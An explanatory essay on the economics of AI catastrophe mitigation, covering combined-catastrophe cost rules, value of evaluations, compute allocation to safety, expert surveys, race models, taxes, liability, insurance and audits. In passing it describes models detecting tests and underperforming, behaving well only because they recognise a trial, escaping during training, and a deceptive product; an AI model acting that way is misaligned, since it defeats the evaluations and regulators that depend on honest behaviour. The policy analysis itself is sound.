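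Other measures are worth more together than apart. An alarm that detects intruders at night prevents no damage if nobody is on duty, and a night team with no alarm may not know about an attack until morning. Suppose the alarm costs $5 million and the team $10 million, and together they prevent $50 million of damage. A ministry that evaluated each measure separately would reject both. It can avoid this by calculating the net benefit of every combination. Ten measures have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can compare quickly, but somebody first has to estimate how the measures affect each other.

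### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Expensive measures can interact even when they address unrelated dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both today and at that later date.

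Suppose there are two identical catastrophes, and preventing each costs 35 per cent of consumption. If risk aversion (η) is 2, people would give up as much as 40 per cent of their consumption to prevent one, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, not 80. After giving up 40 per cent for the first, they would give up at most a third of the remaining 60 per cent for the second, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs. Society should therefore prevent one and accept the other.

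The cause here is that people who have paid to prevent the first catastrophe are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more. The second catastrophe remains just as destructive, unlike in the hospital example, where A left less damage for B to prevent.

Overlooking one of the catastrophes leads to the opposite mistake. If only one existed, people would be richer when it struck and would give up 33 per cent to prevent it. If each project cost 35 per cent, a planner who studied each catastrophe in isolation would therefore reject both, although society should pay for one of them.

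Martin and Pindyck's general rule uses two numbers for each catastrophe: *w*, the largest share of consumption people would give up for ever to prevent it, and τ (tau), the share that prevention would actually cost. They convert both into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

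In their phrase, benefits add but costs multiply. In one of their examples, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Preventing either of the other two is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The scores below are for η = 2.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The second only | 1.28 |
| The first only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
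| The first and second | 1.39 |
| The second and third | 1.41 |

A planner who starts with the best single project and then adds others would prevent the first catastrophe, then one of the others, and stop there, even though the best combination of projects does not include preventing the first.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to rough figures for seven real dangers, not including AI. Preventing any one of them alone was worth the cost. With η at 2, society should still prevent only five and accept the risks of a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept the risks of bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck describe the inputs as speculative, and some are other writers' personal estimates.

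The rule matters much less for the amounts that funders now spend on AI safety. If η is 2, a project worth 40 per cent of consumption raises the benefit-cost ratio required of the next project from 1 to 1.67. A project worth 0.1 per cent raises it to only 1.001, so spending a few billion dollars on AI safety is no reason to do less about pandemics, though spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would be. Small projects can still add up. If each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should stop after about 17. The ordinary test works for projects of any size only in special cases, such as when η is 1.

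### When an evaluation is worth more than a safeguard

With A in place, B just breaks even, so the ministry might do better to spend the money finding out how dangerous the AI model is. Suppose the model gives decisive help in either 0.1 or 0.3 of attempts, and the two are equally likely, so the average is still 0.2.

| Share of attempts with decisive help | Net benefit of A alone ($ million a year) | Net benefit of A and B |
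|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 150 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

A ministry that has to decide now gets $80 million on average with either policy. If an evaluation revealed the true share first, the ministry would buy B only when the share was 0.3, and would get an average of $90 million (half of 30 plus half of 150). The **value of information** is the difference between these two averages:

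average result when deciding after the evaluation − best average result when deciding now

Here it is $10 million a year. An evaluation that costs $3 million is therefore worth more than B, which adds nothing on average.

The same evaluation has no value for deciding about A, because A pays for itself whichever share is correct. Information has value only if at least one possible result would change somebody's decision. If a developer will release a model whatever the tests show, the tests have no value for the release decision, though they may help hospitals prepare.

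If the evaluation gives the right answer only four times in five, its value falls from $10 million to $6 million, and if it is right only half the time, it is worth nothing. A model that detects when it is being tested and performs below its ability could lower the evaluation's accuracy towards that level. Delaying A for a year to wait for results would cost $80 million on average, so the ministry should buy A immediately and use the evaluation to decide about B.

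### Where computing power for safety should come from

An AI company makes similar choices with its computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that starts by giving 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Capability research makes AI models more powerful, while safety research makes them less dangerous. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan asks which choice reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose.

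The numbers depend largely on the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier, in which a full-speed race to AI that outperforms top experts carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Here that race takes 18 months. The hazard rate is

(state risk + transition risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard rate from then on.

Taking computing power from customers reduces their service for a while but leaves capability research on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous level of ability but also means the company spends longer at each level. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger, so computing power taken from capability research lowers the danger by 25 per cent more than the same amount taken from customers.

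Slower progress also harms customers, because it delays both better models and the end of the race, when the half of the computing power used for capability research becomes free. If customers can use all of it at once, their share jumps to 95 per cent. A delay then harms them a great deal, so taking computing power from them now does less harm than taking it from capability research. If they can't use any more than before, the delay harms them little, and it is better to take the computing power from capability research. Taking it from customers does less harm when the share of computing power they can use after the race is above the **funding threshold**, which is 63.5 per cent in the baseline.

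| Assumption changed | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| Research speed responds less to computing power (exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98% |
| Research speed is proportional to computing power | 41% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, instead of half | 116% |
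| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Customers can be asked to give up three times as much service | 106.5% |
| The race lasts 36 months | 61% |

Safety research keeps its 5 per cent, so customers can never have more than 95 per cent, and capability research is always the cheaper source if the threshold is above that. The threshold rises to 240 per cent or falls to 43 per cent depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan describes as a choice about valuation rather than an estimate.

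Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose 2026 registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of the year. The other 73 per cent exceeds the 64 per cent research share at which capability research becomes the cheaper source in every case, so Gan concludes that extra safety work should come from slowing capability research. But Gan notes that the 73 per cent also includes free users, internal use and some safety research. If those uses made up more than 9 percentage points, capability research's share would be below 64 per cent.

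For modest sacrifices at least, when computing power is moved to safety matters more than whether it comes from customers or capability research. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the race, spreading that sacrifice evenly raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to almost 15 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the same sacrifice is used to give safety more than a third of computing power at the start, with the share then falling back to 5 per cent, the chance drops to 51 per cent. Early safety knowledge gives protection for the rest of the race, and customers lose less while computing power is scarce and models are weaker. Letting the company cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

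If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. This does not independently confirm the first result, because Gan scaled the assumed benefit of safety work to match, which makes the hazard rate added up over the whole race fall by about half in both cases. Gan set that benefit so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, an effect nobody has measured.

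The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the race. In a test where the danger continued afterwards, taking 11.5 per cent of service from customers and spreading it evenly left the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent. The figures of 51 and 14 per cent therefore depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts of what a real company would achieve.

Gan also considers a regulator that must set the shares before knowing how safety research works, and chooses them by minimax regret. In some of the 13 versions tested, safety research also speeds up capability research. If customers can use all the freed computing power, knowing in advance whether this happens cuts the largest regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it at all. Within the range Gan tested, productivity hardly changes which policy is best,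 but the effect on capability research changes the losses under each policy. A regulator might therefore learn more from checking whether a safety project also speeds up capabilities than from measuring how well it works, though a wider range of productivity could reverse that.

### What 272 experts expect from mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used expert judgement to compare risks with and without mitigation. Between September and November 2025, they ran a **Delphi study**, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 risks. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant more than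 a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy.

They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations continued as before and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. On average, mitigation lowered the severity of each risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The table shows the average estimated chance of catastrophe for five of the risks, with the final column calculated from the rounded figures.

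| Risk | Without new mitigation | With pragmatic mitigation | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

With mitigation, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe at 12 per cent for environmental harm and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment. They put it at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks. The risks overlap, so adding these chances together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

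The figures measure the experts' beliefs about mitigation rather than its actual effects. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation to one sentence, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have thought of compulsory audits and another of better staff training, so the estimates can't be used to choose between such policies. The scenario also specified that the mitigation efforts were cost-effective, so the results aren't evidence that they would be.

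The experts may also be more worried than most. Some volunteered to take part, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. This tendency could raise the estimates for both scenarios while leaving the difference between them roughly right, but nobody has checked.

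The definition of catastrophe also treats all losses above its limits alike. A mitigation that cut a disaster's cost from $10 trillion to just over $100 billion would prevent almost 99 per cent of the loss without changing the chance of catastrophe.

Even a perfect ranking of risks would not be enough to rank mitigations. Dangerous capabilities have the highest chance of catastrophe in the table, but money might achieve more if spent on a smaller risk that is easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have.

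### Testing a mitigation, and finding where the risk went

The facts that matter most when choosing between mitigations are largely missing for AI. Gan had to assume how much safety research reduces danger, and even the amount of safety research is uncertain. Anthropic estimates that safety takes about 6 per cent of its research computing power, but that figure is based on labels its staff applied as best they could for a single week.

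Some effects can be measured. To test whether measure B cuts the failure rate of hospital defences from 0.1 to 0.06, the ministry could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and hire testers to attack both groups. If B works as claimed, 200 mock attacks on each group should produce about 20 successes in the hospitals without it and 12 in those with it, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 attacks on each group, the ministry should expect about 100 successes and 60, which would be hard to explain by chance. The testers would need to use the same AI tools as criminals and repeat the trial when those tools improve.

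Side effects are easier to miss. Measure A blocks requests for help with hacking, but hospital security staff make similar requests when they look for flaws in their own networks. If blocking those requests made defences fail 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, A would save $80 million a year instead of $100 million. The developer might never notice, because it would see only that the model had refused more requests.

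A mitigation can also move a risk somewhere else. If half the criminals who lose the model's help switch to a rival's model that helps them just as much, A saves $50 million instead of $100 million. If hospitals are better defended, criminals may attack less protected targets, such as water companies. If attacks on those companies cost an extra $40 million a year, B on its own only breaks even for the country, while the health ministry still records a saving of $80 million.

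## Why developers may take more risk than society wants

Like that health ministry, an AI developer can gain from a decision while others bear the losses. The developer keeps the profit from a release, but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought its product. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an **externality**.

### When a release pays only the developer

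Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and give its customers $3 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. The release also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The developer is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that.

- Developer: $2 billion − 0.001 × $500 billion = a gain of $1.5 billion
- Society: $5 billion − 0.001 × $10 trillion = a loss of $5 billion

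The developer proceeds with the release, although it leaves society worse off on average. The developer would accept any risk below 1 in 250, while society should accept no risk above 1 in 2,000. Even an honest and well-informed developer will make this choice if it counts only its own profits and losses.

The developer's owners and staff could also die in a catastrophe, but this does little to reduce their incentive to release. If 10,000 of them each valued their life at $10 million, the developer's possible loss would rise from $500 billion to $600 billion, and the release would still be worth $1.4 billion to them.

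### Racing to be first

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, so if *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

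Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the team gains *e* × *s* × ε/μ. The cost is the extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(e × n)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

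| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. It also becomes more likely when teams know about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

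There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. This result came from exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test. Unsafe players also risked only their own results, so the experiment provides evidence about the pressure to catch up but not about harm to outsiders.

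### Racing towards an expected loss

Teams in Armstrong's race want to win, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race even when winning has a negative expected value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry moves resources from safety to speed, and above a critical number every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI.

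An example with invented figures shows why developers don't stop. Suppose the first AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. If there is no catastrophe, the firm that builds it earns 60 and its rival earns nothing. Building it therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected loss of 50. Joining the race with an even chance of winning reduces that loss to 35, so the firm joins, even though both firms would get zero if neither took part.

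A worse catastrophe would not deter the developers. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, winning would be worth −470 and staying out −500, so the difference would still be 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a two-player race, where the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision.

The cancellation assumes that adding another competitor does not change the chance of catastrophe, which seems doubtful. If joining the race raised that chance from 50 to 55 per cent, the firm would still join if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 (an expected payoff of −41.5, against −50 for staying out), but it would stay out if the loss were 1,000 (−536.5 against −500). Firms that believe their own conduct affects the chance of catastrophe therefore have a selfish reason for restraint, which gets stronger as the possible loss grows.

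### When rivals can hold each other back

Real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the hazard rate is low, but if it is high, they can limit themselves to the pace of safety research without government involvement, because each knows that the other also wants to avoid disaster. At intermediate rates, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

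However, "high" here means high enough to make racing less profitable for the firms. Suppose profits grow at 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. With a constant hazard rate, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms earn more by pacing themselves only if the hazard rate from racing is above 10 per cent a year (half of 20 per cent). Below that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. Ten per cent a year is 1,000 times the risk of death that HSE will tolerate for a member of the public.

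Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to reality for companies that release new models every few months.

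*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the motives for racing, using the AI Futures Project scenario from the previous section. Three developers each decide whether to accept one more month of delay. The table shows, for each motive, how much the delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole race) for a developer to accept it.

| Reason to avoid a month's delay | Cut needed to accept it |
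|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25 points |
| Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.5 points |
| An early arrival improves its chance of winning the market | 7.5 points |
| Total | about 8.3 points |

Under a common rule that served the joint interest of all three developers, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 points. The rule would nearly halt capability research, reducing it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. This would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, or from 25 to about 4 per cent in a less dangerous version of the scenario. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 47 per cent.

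The 7.5 points rest on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose how much an early arrival matters to produce that share. The share of the danger that comes from competition for the market also depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. It is 91 per cent if he removes competition first and 39 per cent if he removes the externality first. In the less dangerous version, competition's share averages 44 per cent across the two orders, so the externality matters slightly more.

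One developer's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If only one developer adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, describes a more hopeful result from his paper, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution makes its competitors slow down too. In Gan's version, rivals may instead speed up slightly when a developer shows a little restraint, if the prize for winning is modest.

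### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Armstrong's result for public capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead. The policy shows that a developer known for caution was unwilling to promise to stop alone, though it doesn't show how much extra risk the company would accept.

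In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Companies trapped in a race would behave like this, since each would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita draws the same inference from companies asking for regulation while investing billions. But public support for a rule is easy for a chief executive to give, and rules can also keep new competitors out.

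Competitive pressure doesn't always override caution, as OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. A deceptive product could have damaged OpenAI's business, so caution was in its own interest, which may explain the decision. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues argued that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because the public reaction would hurt the whole industry. Another expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies have done.

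### Taxes

A **Pigouvian tax** makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. In the release example, outsiders would bear $9.5 trillion of the loss, so the tax would be 0.001 × $9.5 trillion, or $9.5 billion, and the developer would not proceed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists practical advantages of a tax: companies already know how to file returns, governments already audit them, and small firms may not need extra compliance staff.

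The kind of tax matters. A 30 per cent tax on profits would reduce the developer's $2 billion to $1.4 billion, and going ahead would still be worth $0.9 billion. A tax on computing power would slow development, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why even a well-designed tax is not enough when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Suppose the tax is due only if the harm occurs, and the developer could pay it. If the regulator puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 but the developer puts it at 1 in 100,000, the developer's expected tax is $95 million, and it releases the model. The regulator could multiply the tax by 100 to compensate, but only if it knew what the developer believed. The higher tax would stop a developer that shared the regulator's view from releasing a worthwhile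 model.

Charging the developer the regulator's own estimate in advance removes part of the problem. But the developer must also choose between testing its model on a few users and releasing it to everyone. That choice depends on what the developer expects the tests to show, which the regulator can't observe either.

Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore prefer approval in two stages. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the model or withdraw it. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already run such trials, and Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 without a law requiring it. The proposal works best for harms that appear on a small scale and stop when the model is withdrawn. It offers less protection against a model that behaves well because it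 recognises a trial, or one that escapes during training. It also assumes a single developer, so it leaves out the pressure to finish a trial before a rival does.

### Direct limits

A regulator can avoid guessing the right tax by limiting development directly. Gan describes proposals from the AI Futures Project for a monthly ceiling on risk, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a limit on the models that developers use for research. A limit on every developer removes the advantage of racing if nobody can cheat.

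Developers would be tempted to cheat, because a secret advance is worth most when everyone else has slowed down. Inspectors can find and count chips fairly easily, and cloud companies can tell training from customer use. Both would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, especially since some safety research also makes models more capable.

In a market with few firms, a cap on computing power might delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. They suggest that a cautious government-backed project could reduce risk in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down.

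If developers agreed on limits among themselves, they might break competition law. Gan notes that lawyers have raised this concern about regular industry meetings to set safety standards. A limit set by government would largely avoid the problem but would not bind developers abroad. Supporters of a faster American programme often say that China would otherwise overtake the United States. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth pursuing. If they are right, a national limit would do much less harm than its opponents fear.

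Gan also considers a very different remedy, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added to the shared technology, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, developers could publish late or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Criminals could use it too, which Gan's calculation leaves out but which matters greatly for the hospital attacks.

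### Damages beyond what a firm can pay

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms. Unlike a tax, it doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk beforehand, but it stops working when the damage exceeds the company's assets. The developer in the example already stood to lose all of its $500 billion. A court order to pay $10 trillion would add nothing to its possible loss, so the release would still look profitable.

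The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed closing this gap with **punitive damages**, which courts award on top of compensation. A company would pay them when the same kind of danger caused a smaller accident that it could afford. Suppose the release has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage and could easily have been a catastrophe. If a court would add $95 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected payment would be $9.5 billion, the same as under the tax.

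This works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If smaller accidents were only twice as common, the punitive damages would have to be $4.75 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, so they would face the same disagreement as a regulator setting a tax. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 9,500 times the compensation.

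### Compulsory insurance

If the law required developers to insure against harm they couldn't pay for, they would face part of the cost before any accident. An insurer would charge more for a dangerous model and could insist on safeguards. A fair premium for the $9.5 trillion the developer couldn't pay would be $9.5 billion a year if the developer took the same risk every year, but no insurer could pay a claim that large.

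Nuclear power has had a partial solution since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American reactor owners must carry private insurance, and if an accident exceeds one owner's policy, all of them contribute. The insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that level. Sharing the payments gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, but the cap weakens their incentive to prevent very large accidents. If the cap applied to the developer in the example, the developer's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $16 million, making the release more attractive.

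Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the following year. The Act requires insurers to offer the cover, and the government pays much of the cost of very large attacks. Because the government charges no premium in advance, its support keeps insurance available but does little to reward safer customers. The same arrangement for AI could let developers keep their profits while taxpayers bear the largest losses.

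Major insurers are already trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to Guerreiro and co-authors. Specialist policies cover everyday failures, such as a chatbot's mistakes, which cause far smaller losses than a catastrophe would. Written scenarios could help underwriters price larger losses, but wouldn't give insurers the money to cover them.

One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues suggested a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together. It could set minimum standards, share safety research and police its members. Members would know more about each other's practices than an outside insurer would, and each would pay for the others' accidents. But its money would come from the companies most likely to collapse after an AI catastrophe, and it could set standards that new competitors would struggle to meet.

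### Independent audits

An auditor can give regulators, courts and insurers information that only the developer would otherwise have. Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence both include independent audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

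An audit changes a developer's incentives only if a bad result has consequences. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from racing as before. In Gan's scenario, if audits led all three developers to raise safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also race harder, putting 75 per cent into capability research instead of 50. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 per cent.

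Audits could do more when combined with other remedies. An insurer could use them to set premiums, and a regulator could use them to enforce a limit. They could also reveal hidden progress, which Fudenberg and Koh say threatens restraint.

### Is new regulation the right answer?

There is a good case that existing liability law is enough for many harms, but not for losses that no company could pay. In the earlier example, an attack on a hospital network costs $500 million, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay for hundreds of them. If courts reliably made the developer pay whenever its model gave decisive help, the developer would have a strong reason to prevent such attacks, and no regulator would need to predict them. However, victims might struggle to prove that the model made the difference. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that compulsory testing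 was not enough by itself, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

Critics of regulation also warn that it protects large firms. A company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits and licences far more easily than a new competitor, and another of Saeri's experts expected the largest providers to lobby for rules that suited them. In the race models, fewer competitors usually means less danger, so protecting large firms might reduce the risk of catastrophe. But it could also concentrate power, which Saeri's experts considered almost as likely to end in catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. A regulator can limit the problem by applying the strictest rules only to developers of the most capable models.

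In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) see an economy organised around endless growth as the underlying cause of this risk-taking. They argue that competition, profit and speed work against safety, and that AI developed in such an economy will probably not serve human wellbeing. They propose capping resource use, treating AI as a shared resource, aiming for "enough" instead of the maximum, and favouring AI tools over systems that act on their own.

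This partly fits the release example, because a developer that didn't seek profit would have less reason to go ahead. But an externality can arise without a profit motive, whenever someone gains while others bear the loss. The Soviet Union built and ran Chernobyl without private reactor companies competing for customers. Governments that wanted AI for military power could race to develop it even if their economies had stopped growing. Some of the proposals, such as resource caps, could limit AI directly without a new economic system. But a country that adopted them alone would face the same problem as Gan's single cautious developer, since its rivals could carry on.
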